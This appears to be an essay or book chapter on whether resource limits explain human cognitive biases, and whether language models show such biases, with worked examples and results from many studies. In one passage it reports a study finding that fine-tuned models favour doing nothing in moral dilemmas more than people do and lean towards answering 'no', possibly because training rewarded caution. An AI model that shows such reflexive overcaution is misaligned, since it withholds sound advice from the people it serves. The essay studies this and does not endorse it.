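Even a perfect checker can't verify that the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose somebody wants to prove that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, which is an open problem. They ask the machine to show that, however far we count, there are two larger primes that differ by at most two, but forget to require that the primes be different. The machine can then use the same prime twice. Its proof will be valid, but it will establish only Euclid's result that there are infinitely many primes.

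Most questions outside mathematics have no formal proof. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, suggests checking whether a chosen body of evidence supports an answer, and proves that a computer can do this under certain conditions. He distinguishes support from truth, because an answer can be correct without support or false despite it. A checker that compared the forecaster's predictions with the readings on his faulty barometer would have approved them all.

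## Would the best possible limited agent show human biases?

A machine that has to make mistakes could still make very different ones from ours. But some economists and psychologists have worked out the best program for an agent with little memory or time, and found that it has some human biases. If they are right, a machine with the same limits should share those biases, and removing them would make it perform worse.

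Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, turned this idea into a general method for psychologists to investigate whether people are bounded-optimal. The researcher describes a problem the mind has to solve, the procedures it might use, and the time and computation each one requires. The researcher then works out which procedure best balances good results against these requirements and compares it with what people do. If the two differ, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again.

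### Five memory states

In *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, Wilson (2003) asked how an agent should handle evidence when it can't remember much of it. *Econometrica* published a revised version in 2014.

Suppose a manager has to decide whether a new employee is good or bad, and both are equally likely at first. Reports arrive one at a time. Two thirds of the reports on a good employee are favourable, and two thirds of those on a bad one are unfavourable. After each report there is a tiny chance that the manager has to decide immediately, so he expects to see a great many reports but never knows which will be the last.

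With unlimited memory he would count the reports of each kind and almost certainly decide correctly in the end. Wilson's agent has only a fixed number of memory states. If there are five, the manager remembers nothing about the past except a number from 1 (most convinced that the employee is bad) to 5 (most convinced that he is good). Wilson proves that the best program then works like this:

1. Start in state 3.
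2. In states 2, 3 and 4, move up one state after a favourable report and down one after an unfavourable report.
3. In state 5, stay there after a favourable report. After an unfavourable one, move down to state 4 with a small probability, and otherwise ignore the report. State 1 works the same way in reverse.
4. When the time comes, keep the employee in states 4 and 5, and dismiss him in states 1 and 2. Either decision will do in state 3.

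The third step looks irrational, but it has a purpose. The manager is best informed in states 1 and 5, so he wants to be in one of them when he has to decide. If he left state 5 after every unfavourable report, he would decide correctly 84 per cent of the time in the long run. If he never left it, a few misleading reports at the start could settle the matter for good, and he would be right 80 per cent of the time. If he leaves after one contrary report in 100, he is right about 94 per cent of the time. That is close to the most that any program with five states can achieve. For $N$ states and reports that are correct with probability $\rho$, the limit is

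$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\right)^{N-1}},$$

which is 16/17 here.

This program gives too much weight to first impressions. Two favourable reports followed by two unfavourable ones will almost certainly leave the manager in state 5, while the same four reports in the opposite order will leave him in state 1. A manager who could keep count would see that the reports cancel out. Over a very long series, the latest reports matter most instead.

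The manager also overreacts to weak evidence and underreacts to strong evidence. One favourable report should make him 67 per cent sure that the employee is good, but it moves him to state 4, where he is 80 per cent sure. He can never be more than 94 per cent sure, even after hundreds of reports that nearly all agree.

Wilson uses the same program to explain how mixed evidence can make people disagree more. Two people read four studies on whether the death penalty deters crime. One slightly doubts that it does and starts in state 2, and the other slightly believes it does and starts in state 4. The first and last studies find no deterrence, and the middle two find some. The doubter drops to state 1 after the first study and will probably stay there. The believer moves to 3, back to 4, then to 5, and will probably ignore the last study. In that case, both end up more convinced of their original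 views, although the evidence was evenly balanced.

Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper reported this pattern in 1979, when they gave the same research to 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. But the students found fault with the studies they disliked, while Wilson's agents understand every study correctly and then neglect some. When Arthur Miller and colleagues repeated the experiment in 1993, they found polarisation mainly in students' own reports of how their views had changed, and much less when they compared views measured before and after.

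A shortage of memory should rarely lead a computer to the wrong decision on a question that it knows about in advance, if the evidence clearly points one way or the other. The five states of this program fit into three bits of memory, and with 21 states the manager could be right 99.9999 per cent of the time. Twenty bits provide more than a million states, and a gigabyte has room for 400 million questions at 20 bits each. Deciding what to keep from a long document is harder when nobody has asked a question about it yet. *Optimally Imprecise Memory and Biased Forecasts* (2022) models forecasters who face a larger penalty for storing more complex information. Their forecasts are systematically biased and can overreact to news, but the bias disappears when the penalty is negligible.

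Wilson's program also depends on the employee staying good or bad forever. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, consider a world that occasionally switches between good and bad. An agent there has to notice the switch, so it does badly if it clings to its opinion. They found a simple program without sticky end states, but did not find the best one. In a simulation where the world switched about once in 1,000 rounds, a five-state version earned more than 0.4 per round, while an agent told about every switch could expect only 0.5.

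### Evidence that takes effort to read

Halpern and colleagues also derive first impressions and polarisation without limiting memory, by assuming that evidence takes effort to absorb. Suppose two jurors read reports that each point to the right verdict two times in three. A correct verdict is worth €100 to each juror, and reading a report takes effort equivalent to losing €4. The best rule is then to stop reading once either verdict is 80 per cent likely.

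One juror starts 67 per cent sure that the defendant is innocent, and the other starts 67 per cent sure that he is guilty. The first report suggests innocence and the next three suggest guilt. The first juror reaches 80 per cent after one report, so he stops and votes to acquit. The second juror falls to 50 per cent after the first report, returns to 67 after the second, reaches 80 after the third and votes to convict. Had the first juror read all four reports, he would have been 67 per cent sure that the defendant was guilty.

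Both jurors are using the best rule for someone who finds reading this laborious. If reading a report took them very little effort, they would demand much stronger evidence before stopping, and would usually agree. A machine that reads quickly and uses few resources therefore has less reason to stop at a first impression. It may still have to stop at some point if each piece of evidence requires a laboratory experiment.

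### Deciding on a single sample

People may also save effort by imagining only a few possible outcomes. When people are told that a cake has been in the oven for 45 minutes and asked to predict its total baking time, their median answer is close to the best statistical forecast. But individual answers vary as if each person had thought of one or two cakes. In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) asked when so little thought would be enough. They call each imagined outcome a sample and assume that more likely outcomes come to mind more often.

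A driver has to choose between a bridge and a tunnel, and her experience implies a 70 per cent chance that the bridge is faster. If she could use all of that experience, she would always take the bridge and be right 70 per cent of the time. If she imagines one journey and goes by that, she takes the bridge 70 per cent of the time and is right with probability

$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58.$$

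If she imagines three journeys and follows the majority, she takes the bridge 78.4 per cent of the time and is right with probability

$$0.784 \times 0.7 + 0.216 \times 0.3 \approx 0.614.$$

The extra samples take time. If the journey takes $a$ times as long as imagining it once, she makes $0.58/(a+1)$ correct choices per unit of time with one sample and $0.614/(a+3)$ with three. The two rates are equal when $a$ is about 33.5, so one sample is better than three for any shorter journey. When $a$ is below 6.25, she does even better by choosing at random, which takes no thinking time.

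A driver who takes the tunnel 30 per cent of the time seems irrational to an observer who knows that the bridge is usually faster. Psychologists call this probability matching and often see it in experiments. In the calculation it is a sensible way to save time, but only because a wrong choice loses nothing except the time it takes. If a wrong choice loses as much as a right one gains, three samples become better than one once the journey takes about 3.8 times as long as a sample. Vul and colleagues average over every possible probability instead of fixing it at 70 per cent. With equal gains and losses, they find that one sample is best when acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling.

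The result depends on how fast the agent thinks compared with how fast it acts. A machine that simulates an outcome in a tenth of a second can run six million simulations in the time a week-long treatment takes, so it would be foolish to choose the treatment after only one.

Mozer, Pashler and Homaei fitted the data on everyday predictions with a simple heuristic in which each person knows only a small sample of past cases. They consider reasoning from two samples quite different from Bayesian reasoning. They disagree with Vul and colleagues mostly about what to call the procedure, since both groups think people rely on very few cases.

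### Anchoring as stopping early

Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012), in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, apply similar reasoning to people who start from a number and adjust too little. In their model, a person starts with a guess and repeatedly considers small random changes to it, usually accepting those that make it more plausible. After enough steps, the starting point no longer affects the answer. But the answer is reasonably good well before then, so someone whose time is valuable should stop while it is still too close to the starting point.

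In a simplified version, each adjustment halves the remaining error. The estimator is typically 32 units off at the start, each unit of error costs her €1, and each adjustment takes €3 worth of time. The first three adjustments save her €16, €8 and €4. A fourth would save only €2, so she stops 4 units off, in the direction of her starting point. Since she can't tell how far off she is in a particular case, she makes three adjustments every time and is left with an eighth of whatever error she started with.

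The model predicts that people will adjust less when the penalty for taking time is high and more when the penalty for errors is high. Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested this by asking people to predict when a man waiting at a bus stop would depart. Participants saw the timetable, ten earlier departures and the time he reached the stop. They could earn up to 100 points for each prediction. In some rounds they lost 30 points for every second they took, and in some they lost 10 points for every unit of error.

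The first experiment used 24 people, who chose their own starting points. The second used 43, who first had to say whether the man would leave before or after a given time, which was three minutes after either the first or the second bus was due. People given the later time predicted an average delay of 12.1 minutes, compared with 10.0 for those given the earlier one. The table shows how far people moved from the starting point toward the actual departure time, as a share of the total distance.

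| Condition | Own starting point | Given starting point |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty for time or errors | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Penalty for errors only | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Penalty for time only | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| Penalty for both | 42.5% | 32.0% |

People adjusted most when they lost points only for errors and least when they lost points only for taking time, as the model predicts. The percentages themselves are less informative, because the actual departure times were partly random and even a perfect forecaster would have covered less than 100 per cent of the distance. The experiment shows that people put in more effort when the reward for it is greater, but not that they put in the best amount. Lieder and colleagues point out that they tested only two levels of each penalty, so people might just switch between a fast way of estimating and a slow one.

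Early stopping also doesn't explain why anybody starts from a number on a wheel of fortune. *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder et al., 2017) suggests that this comes from ordinary conversation, where somebody who asks whether a quantity is more or less than 65 usually has a reason for choosing 65, so the number is a useful hint. That fits the finding that anchoring shrinks or vanishes when the anchor is random. A machine that knew the number came from a wheel could start from its own best guess with little extra computation. It might still stop adjusting too early, but the wheel wouldn't influence its answer.

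### The conjunction fallacy from unequal samples

Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater have a model of probability judgements in *The Bayesian Sampler* (2020). They assume that people estimate a probability by imagining a few cases and counting, and then allow for the fact that a small sample can mislead. If the statement is true in $S$ of $N$ imagined cases, the estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{S+\beta}{N+2\beta}.$$

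The number $\beta$ determines how strongly the estimate is pulled towards one half. With $\beta = 1$, this is the rule the game-playing program used to estimate its chance of winning from a few simulations. The rule is sensible because someone who imagines three cases, none of which includes the event, shouldn't conclude that the event is impossible.

The pull is stronger when the sample is smaller. Zhu and his co-authors propose that people draw fewer samples for "A and B" than for A, which could happen because conjunctions are harder to imagine. Say that 5 per cent of women who fit Linda's description are bank tellers and 4 per cent are feminist bank tellers. With $\beta = 1$, eight samples for the first statement and three for the second, the average estimates are

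$$\frac{8 \times 0.05 + 1}{10} = 14\%, \qquad \frac{3 \times 0.04 + 1}{5} = 22.4\%.$$

Usually the samples include neither kind of woman, so the estimates are 1/10 for the single statement and 1/5 for the conjunction. Somebody who judges this way will rate the conjunction higher about 70 per cent of the time. With eight samples for each statement, this would happen by chance only about 20 per cent of the time. The model also makes the testable prediction that the fallacy should become rare when both probabilities are well above one half, because the smaller sample then pulls the estimate for the conjunction down.

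Each estimate is reasonable on its own, but the best limited agent wouldn't produce them separately. It could imagine eight women once and count both the bank tellers and the feminist bank tellers among them, so the second count couldn't exceed the first. This takes eight samples instead of eleven and removes the error. The model may therefore describe how people come to commit the conjunction fallacy, but it doesn't follow that limited resources force them to. A machine would have more trouble avoiding the error if it answered the two questions weeks apart and hadn't kept the sample.

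### When coherence costs too much

In *Computationally Tractable Choice* (2022), the economist Modibo Camara studies agents that have to make many choices at once. He shows that if such an agent's choices are tractable and obey the expected-utility axioms, it must behave as though it had split the problem into smaller parts and dealt with them more or less separately, which economists call choice bracketing. The result depends on a conjecture similar to P ≠ NP.

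Bracketing does no harm when the parts don't affect each other. A trader with two market stalls who wants the highest total profit can pick the best product for each stall separately, and her choices will be quick and coherent. Suppose instead that she only wants to pay the rent, and one good stall would cover it. There is a 60 per cent chance of sun, when ice cream sells, and a 40 per cent chance of rain, when umbrellas sell. If she chooses for each stall separately, she sells ice cream at both and has a 60 per cent chance of paying the rent. If she sells ice cream at one and umbrellas at the other, she is certain to pay it.

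She can easily compare the four combinations for two stalls. With 100 stalls there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, and if sales depend on many different events, finding the best one can be NP-hard. A good shortcut is to fill the stalls one at a time, always choosing the product that adds most to the chance of paying the rent. This guarantees at least half of the best possible chance. But these choices need not maximise any single utility function, so an observer could see her violate the axioms. Camara proves that for some goals, an agent is better off with a shortcut that violates the axioms than with any tractable rule that obeys them.

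This is a strong argument against demanding perfect coherence from a machine that has to make large, interconnected decisions, but it is a weaker excuse for people, who also consider small decisions separately. In a 1981 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to make two choices at once, and 73 per cent picked a combination that gave a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. They could have had a 25 per cent chance of winning $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750. A machine could have avoided this mistake with a few additions, because there were only four combinations to compare.

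### Can any behaviour be made to look optimal?

Critics doubt how much these models explain, because the modeller chooses the agent's limits. In *Suboptimality in Perceptual Decision Making* (2018), Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison reviewed many perceptual tasks in which people fall short of the best possible performance. They warned that a researcher can make almost any behaviour look optimal by changing the assumptions about people's beliefs, goals or limits. They recommended that researchers test how people actually make decisions and worry less about whether the decisions are optimal.

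Wherever the estimator who halves her error with each adjustment stops, some cost per adjustment would make that choice optimal. Stopping after three adjustments is optimal for any cost between €2 and €4, and stopping after five is optimal for any cost between 50 cents and €1. Nobody can observe her actual cost directly.

Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus raised a broader objection in a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths's article. They accept that limited computation partly explains human failings, but think it is far from a complete explanation and that both everyday observation and many experiments contradict the stronger claim.

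The bus experiment partly answers the first criticism, because the researchers set the penalties themselves and predicted how behaviour would change. But even when errors were penalised and time was not, people still stopped well short of the actual departure times. Random delays may explain this, but participants may also have wanted to finish the experiment, and nobody measured whether they did.

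The problem is smaller for machines because an engineer can measure how much time and memory a computation uses, then check whether another program would do better on the same computer. If one would, the first program's errors were avoidable, even if a model with invented figures for time and memory would fit them well.

### Beliefs that suit the believer

Errors that favour the person who makes them are especially hard to explain with models of limited resources. In 1995 Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer had pairs of people negotiate over a lawsuit about a road accident. One person played the injured plaintiff and the other the defendant. Both read the same evidence and predicted what a judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy. Plaintiffs tended to predict larger awards than defendants did. When people learned their roles before reading the evidence,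 28 per cent of the pairs failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent when they learned them afterwards.

Everyone had the same evidence, and nothing suggests that the people who knew their roles had less memory or thought more slowly. The difference was that they had an interest in one answer while they read. Limited computation can explain why they missed some of the evidence, but not why they missed the part that hurt their own side. A machine with no stake in the outcome has no reason to make this error, though one rewarded for winning arguments might.

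However, some beliefs that look self-serving may be reasonable. In a 1981 survey by Ola Svenson, 93 per cent of a group of American students rated themselves as more skilful than the median driver. The economists Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra later showed that results like this don't always imply a mistake. Imagine that half of all drivers are good and never crash, while half are bad and have a 50 per cent chance of having crashed by now. Three quarters of drivers then have a clean record, and each can correctly conclude that they have a two-thirds chance of being a good driver. So 75 per cent of drivers can reasonably think they are probably in the better half. Svenson's students may not have reasoned this way, but the survey doesn't rule it out.

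### Less bias with the same brain

If people were already making the best use of their brains, a short lesson shouldn't make them much less biased without making them worse at something else. Carey Morewedge and colleagues tested such lessons in *Debiasing Decisions* (2015). Participants either played a computer game that gave them practice and personal feedback or watched an instructional video. One experiment covered the tendency to explain behaviour by character instead of circumstances, the tendency to think oneself less biased than others, and confirmation bias, and the other covered judging probability by resemblance, assuming that other people think as we do, and anchoring.

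The games reduced bias by at least 32 per cent immediately, and the videos by at least 19 per cent. At least two months later, the reductions were still at least 24 per cent for the games and 19 per cent for the videos. The participants did not need better memory or faster processing to improve. They had learned a better procedure that their brains could already run, so at least part of their earlier bias came from using a worse one.

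A defender of resource rationality can answer that people may avoid better procedures in daily life because they take more effort than they are worth. That is possible, and researchers could test it by measuring how long trained people take and whether they do worse at something else. The defender can also reply that learning a procedure takes time and effort, so people may be making the best use of what they have learned so far. Neither reply implies that a machine would need the bias, because a designer can find the better procedure once and install it in every copy.

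### Which biases a limited machine would share

Lieder (2020) goes furthest in defending human judgement, claiming in a summary of his research to refute the view that anchoring and availability show people to be fundamentally irrational. Availability is the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily it comes to mind, which leads people to overestimate how often dramatic events such as plane crashes happen. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* proposes that this tendency makes good use of limited time. If an accident happens on one journey in 1,000, somebody who imagines ten journeys at random will miss it 99 per cent of the time and may ignore a serious danger. Thinking about extreme outcomes more often than they occur helps people make better decisions, but it can also make them seem more common than they are.

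That argument and the earlier ones suggest the following division.

| Bias | Do limited resources explain it? | Would a limited machine need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Clinging to first impressions | Yes, if memory is tiny or evidence is costly | Rarely, when evidence is cheap to store and read |
| Probability matching | Yes, if thinking is slow and errors are cheap | Only for very fast decisions |
| Staying too close to one's own first guess | Largely | Yes, when it has to stop early |
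| Overestimating extreme events | Plausibly | Only if it can't correct for having thought about them more often |
| Following a number known to be random | No | No |
| Changing a choice when only the wording changes | No, in simple cases | No |
| Self-serving judgements | No | No |
| The conjunction fallacy | Disputed | No, if it uses one sample for both statements |
| Becoming more extreme on mixed evidence | Disputed | Only with severe limits on memory or reading |
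| Overconfidence | Disputed | Only if it can't keep track of how much evidence it has seen |

People disagree about overconfidence partly because the word covers several different errors. Wilson's manager is too sure after one report because he can't remember how many he has read. In state 4 he may have seen one report or thousands, and 80 per cent is the right belief on average over the long run. Extra memory states used in the same way wouldn't correct his overconfidence, but keeping a count of the reports would. The people in *Judgment under Uncertainty* who gave ranges that were much too narrow could have corrected their error more easily, by widening the ranges without remembering or calculating anything more.

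## Do language models make human errors?

Language models can do many kinds of mental work, and researchers can ask a model the same question thousands of times and count the wrong answers. They are therefore the best available test of whether a machine can have human abilities without human errors.

### Able but uneven

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a person. This length rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, to about 16 hours for Mythos, a 2026 model from Anthropic. These are mostly programming tasks with a clear test of success, so the figures don't apply to everything people do.

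The tasks that a leading model completes 80 per cent of the time have grown longer since GPT-4, but they are still only about a fifth as long as those it completes half the time. For Mythos, the 80 per cent length would be about three hours. People's success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer. It drops from 80 to 50 per cent when a task becomes 25 times as long, while a model's drops by the same amount when a task becomes five times as long. Mineault and colleagues suggest that this is because people notice when a job is going badly and change their approach. Part of the difference may instead come from pooling people of different skill, since experts keep succeeding on long tasks that other people fail.

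They also asked three leading models of late 2025 to write a web page for practising chess positions in which White can mate in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code for a board with draggable pieces, but most often filled it with impossible positions, such as one where it is White's turn and Black is already in check. A novice programmer might have struggled with the board but would have checked that the puzzles worked. Newer models may well get this right, but the example shows how a machine can do the hard part of a job better than most people and fail at a part that few people would get wrong.

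### The first tests

Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave GPT-3 classic psychology problems and reported in 2023 that it made several human errors, including the one about Linda. In the same year, Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski found that such errors had weakened or vanished in ChatGPT. They used questions like this one: A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Many people answer 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents.

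In 2024 Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi tested seven language models on a dozen problems, mostly from Tversky and Kahneman's work. The models often failed, but many of their wrong answers were not the ones people give. Some were arithmetic mistakes. A model could also give different answers when asked the same question again. All seven models are now out of date.

### Base rates and conjunctions

Suppose 1 per cent of people have a disease, and a test comes out positive for 90 per cent of those who have it and 10 per cent of those who don't. Of 10,000 people, 90 sick ones and 990 healthy ones will test positive, so someone who tests positive has a 90 in 1,080 chance of being sick, or about 8 per cent. When David Eddy described a similar problem in 1982, he reported that most doctors put the chance at about 75 per cent. They had neglected the base rate, the share of people who have the disease.

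Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, wrote 24 new scenarios of this kind and gave them to five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3-8B, which is far smaller than the others. In a trial run, all five came so close to the correct probabilities that there was almost no neglect to study.

Jhang also wrote new character sketches modelled on the Linda problem. Tomasz, for example, is 34, hikes nearly every weekend and lists every bird species he sees. GPT-6.1 Sol put the chance that he drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club at 2 per cent. On average, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini at its higher reasoning setting correctly rated such conjunctions as clearly less probable than the unlikely statement alone. But the averages don't show how many individual conjunctions they rated as more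 probable.

The models did worse when they were given one statement at a time. In four of the six set-ups (Jhang ran Gemini at two settings), their probability estimate for the conjunction rose by 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points relative to the single statement when each came in a separate conversation instead of all together. A machine can easily make the check that prevents the Linda error only if it has both statements in view.

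Jhang cites a 2026 study by Imannezhad and colleagues in which 18.8 per cent of GPT-5's judgements broke the conjunction rule, compared with 58.5 per cent of people's. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports rates of 0 to 10 per cent for five other models on 50 items.

The same five models did much worse on a less famous rule. If a forecaster hears that snow is likely, then that it will be heavy, and then that the ploughs have broken down, each report should raise her probability that the road will close. In 96 items where the evidence all pointed in one direction, the models' probabilities moved the wrong way between 27 and 47 per cent of the time. The models had apparently learned to avoid one famous kind of incoherence without becoming coherent in general.

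### Familiar questions

Psychologists have described the Linda problem in many articles and textbooks, so any large collection of text will contain the problem and its solution. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a decision model called Jev on the original and edited versions of a conjunction problem. Jev chose the right answer in all 500 runs of the original and in none of the 500 runs of the edited version. The average probability it assigned to the right answer fell from about 90 per cent to less than 3 per cent. Jev had most likely learned the answer to a famous question without learning the rule behind it, although the editing may also have made the wrong answer more plausible.

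Familiarity with a problem can also make a model look worse than it is, because the same textbooks describe the mistake people make. In a 2024 experiment cited by Jhang, Chadimová and colleagues replaced the suggestive words in a Linda-style problem with meaningless codes, and the models broke the conjunction rule less often.

New questions such as Jhang's keep a model from recalling a memorized answer, but it can still use a memorized method. Its training data may include thousands of textbooks that give the formula for base rates. I would not count this as a flaw, since a doctor who gets the problem right has usually learned the method from a book too.

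### Anchors, wording and moral choices

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven models on six biases, using five business decisions for each bias. Each decision had a plain version and a version with an irrelevant change, such as a stray number. The models answered by picking a point on a scale. The score is the average shift between the two versions as a share of the scale's range, and it is positive if the answers shifted the way people's usually do. On an 11-point scale, a score of +0.16 is a shift of 1.6 points.

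| Bias | Average score | Models that shifted as people do |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.16 | 7 of 7 |
| Availability | −0.04 | 1 of 7 |
| Escalation (putting more into a failing project because of past spending) | −0.07 | 0 of 7 |
| Confirmation bias | −0.14 | 0 of 7 |
| Framing | −0.34 | 0 of 7 |
| Loss aversion (minding a loss more than an equal gain) | −0.59 | 0 of 7 |

Anchoring was the only bias that the models showed in the same direction as people. On framing problems, the models changed their answers with the wording, but in the opposite direction to people. That is just as inconsistent as the human error, and a test for only the human error would not have detected it.

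With five decisions per bias, only the anchoring and framing results are statistically reliable. Kraishan tested no human participants and took the direction in which people's answers shift from earlier research. Malberg and colleagues, who wrote the decisions, had earlier found mostly human-like shifts in an older set of models, but they scored the answers differently.

Jhang's anchoring test compares the effect of irrelevant numbers with that of useful hints. If the true answer was 300, the prompt included either 200 or 450 and attributed it to either a random-number generator or a reliable source. An index of 0 means that the number had no effect, and 1 means that the answers moved in full proportion to it. With random numbers, the index was about 0.95 for Qwen3-8B but only 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b, a larger model. It was also small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5. But GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini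 had memorised many of the answers, so those questions did not require them to estimate. Kraishan's test used business decisions with no such answers to recall, which may be why every model in it showed anchoring.

People tend to judge harm they cause by acting as worse than equal harm they allow by doing nothing, which psychologists call omission bias. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, compared several models' responses to moral dilemmas with those of a representative sample of 285 Americans and found that the models favoured doing nothing even more than the people did. In a second experiment, most of the models, unlike the human participants, also leaned towards answering "no" even when rewording the question reversed what "no" meant. Such a model may advise against reporting a colleague when asked "Should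 I report him?" and against keeping quiet when asked "Should I keep quiet?"

### Three possible causes

A language model could acquire a bias in three ways. It may copy human errors during pretraining, when it learns to predict an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. Developers then fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its replies, which can remove errors or add new ones. The model may also lack the computation to avoid some errors, which a machine that had learned nothing from people might make too.

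Itay Itzhak and colleagues tried to separate the first two causes in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) by swapping the fine-tuning data between models with different pretraining. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared only their fine-tuning data, so pretraining is the likelier source of most of the biases the team measured. This doesn't prove that the models copied the biases from people, because pretrained models also differ in their design.

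Fine-tuning seems to matter more for the moral biases. Cheung and her co-authors compared models before and after fine-tuning for conversation, and concluded that the preference for inaction and the tendency to say "no" both probably came from fine-tuning. A company could easily produce both unintentionally by rewarding its chatbot for caution. In an earlier paper, Itzhak and other colleagues also found that fine-tuning can introduce biases that the original model lacked. Kraishan hypothesizes that fine-tuning may also explain the reversed biases, if training models to sound rational pushes them past neutral.

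The case for limited computation as an explanation of language models' errors starts with *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024), which found that models depart from the laws of probability in systematic, human-like ways. When Zhu and Griffiths asked for the same probability repeatedly, the answers varied most for probabilities near 50 per cent and least for those near 0 or 100 per cent. They link this pattern to the Bayesian sampler, a theory in which people estimate a probability by imagining a few cases. If someone imagines four cases, the share containing the event is typically off by 25 percentage points when the true probability is 50 per cent, and by 15 points when it is 10 per cent.

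This evidence also fits the other explanations. Answers near 0 per cent have little room to vary, however the model produces them. A model that had copied many people's judgements would also copy the variation in those judgements.

Giving a model more computation is a more direct test. Many recent models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can ask for more or less of it. Kraishan compared reasoning models with closely related models that answered immediately, or with the same models with reasoning turned off. The reasoning models were no less biased, and more reasoning did not reliably reduce any model's biases.

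However, the amounts of reasoning were small. GPT-5.1 wrote only about 117 tokens (words or pieces of words) whether the limit was 1,024 or 8,192, and no model averaged more than about 3,400. An instruction to restate every number before answering slightly reduced anchoring in all five anchoring decisions, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance. If the result holds up, a better procedure reduced this bias more than extra computation did.

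*Latent Coherence* (2026) also found no link with the length of reasoning. It tested seven leading models on the law of total probability. Suppose a model gives a 30 per cent chance that a flight leaves late, an 80 per cent chance of missing the connection if it does, and a 10 per cent chance if it doesn't. It should then put the overall chance of missing the connection at

$$0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 31\%.$$

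Coherence varied about 4.5-fold between the models. The violations that persisted were specific to particular questions, and the model's answers to those questions also tended to be further from the truth. These results count against the idea that most of a model's incoherence would disappear if it reasoned for longer. They don't show that computation is irrelevant, since more reasoning clearly helps models with mathematics.

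### Does greater ability bring coherence?

Omohundro expected capable machines to remove the inconsistencies in their preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for signs of this in 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked the models which of two they would prefer. They then gave each event $x$ an average utility $m_x$ and a spread $s_x$, chosen so that the probability of preferring $x$ to $y$ came as close as possible to

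$$\Phi(z), \qquad \text{where } z = \frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{s_x^2 + s_y^2}}.$$

Here $z$ is the difference between the average utilities relative to their spreads, and $\Phi$ converts it into a probability. If two events have average utilities of 2 and 1, and each has a spread of 0.5, the model should prefer the first about 92 per cent of the time. No choice of utilities can predict preferences well if they often form cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

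The formula fitted larger models better. The largest models had circular preferences among three events (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) less than 1 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected if they answered by tossing a coin. Larger models also came closer to expected utility when a choice involved gambles.

Other tests of preferences gave partly similar results. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), utilities fitted to seven newer models correctly predicted 94 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), which tested choices between investments, found no circular preferences in 95.7 to 100 per cent of the sets of three options it checked. But some of its models favoured an option for its position when the options were nearly identical. The models' choices between two options could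 also depend on a third, as when a diner who prefers fish to steak switches to steak on hearing that there is also chicken.

Coherent preferences need not be reasonable ones. GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives.

Larger models also came closer to a well-known human pattern in how they valued delayed money. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a different amount later. As models grew, a hyperbolic curve described their choices better. On such a curve, the value of €100 in $n$ months might be $100/(1+0.2n)$. Someone who discounts this way takes €100 today over €115 next month, which is worth only €95.83 to him now. But he prefers €115 in 13 months to €100 in 12, because these are worth €31.94 and €29.41. When the year has passed, he will change his mind and take the €100. This breaks none of the axioms, which apply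 to preferences at one moment, but he can't be trusted to carry out his own plan.

### When pooled answers look consistent

Mazeika and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders and pooled the answers. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) show how pooling can create a ranking that isn't there. They asked five models which of two wrongs was worse, using sets of examples at six levels of severity, with the options in two orders. In 36 of the 60 sets, the more likely answers fitted a single ranking, but only 8 sets did when every preference had to hold at least 90 per cent of the time. Swapping the order of the options changed the ranking, or the way the answers failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. Yet when the researchers averaged each model's answers over all its sets, four of the five models seemed to have a consistent ranking.

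The table shows how this can happen, with invented figures for three wrongs.

| Judgement | First set | Second set | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruelty is worse than cheating | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Cheating is worse than disloyalty | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Disloyalty is worse than cruelty | 60% | 20% | 40% |

The majority answers form a cycle in the first set and the reverse cycle in the second. In the averages, cruelty ranks first, cheating second and disloyalty third.

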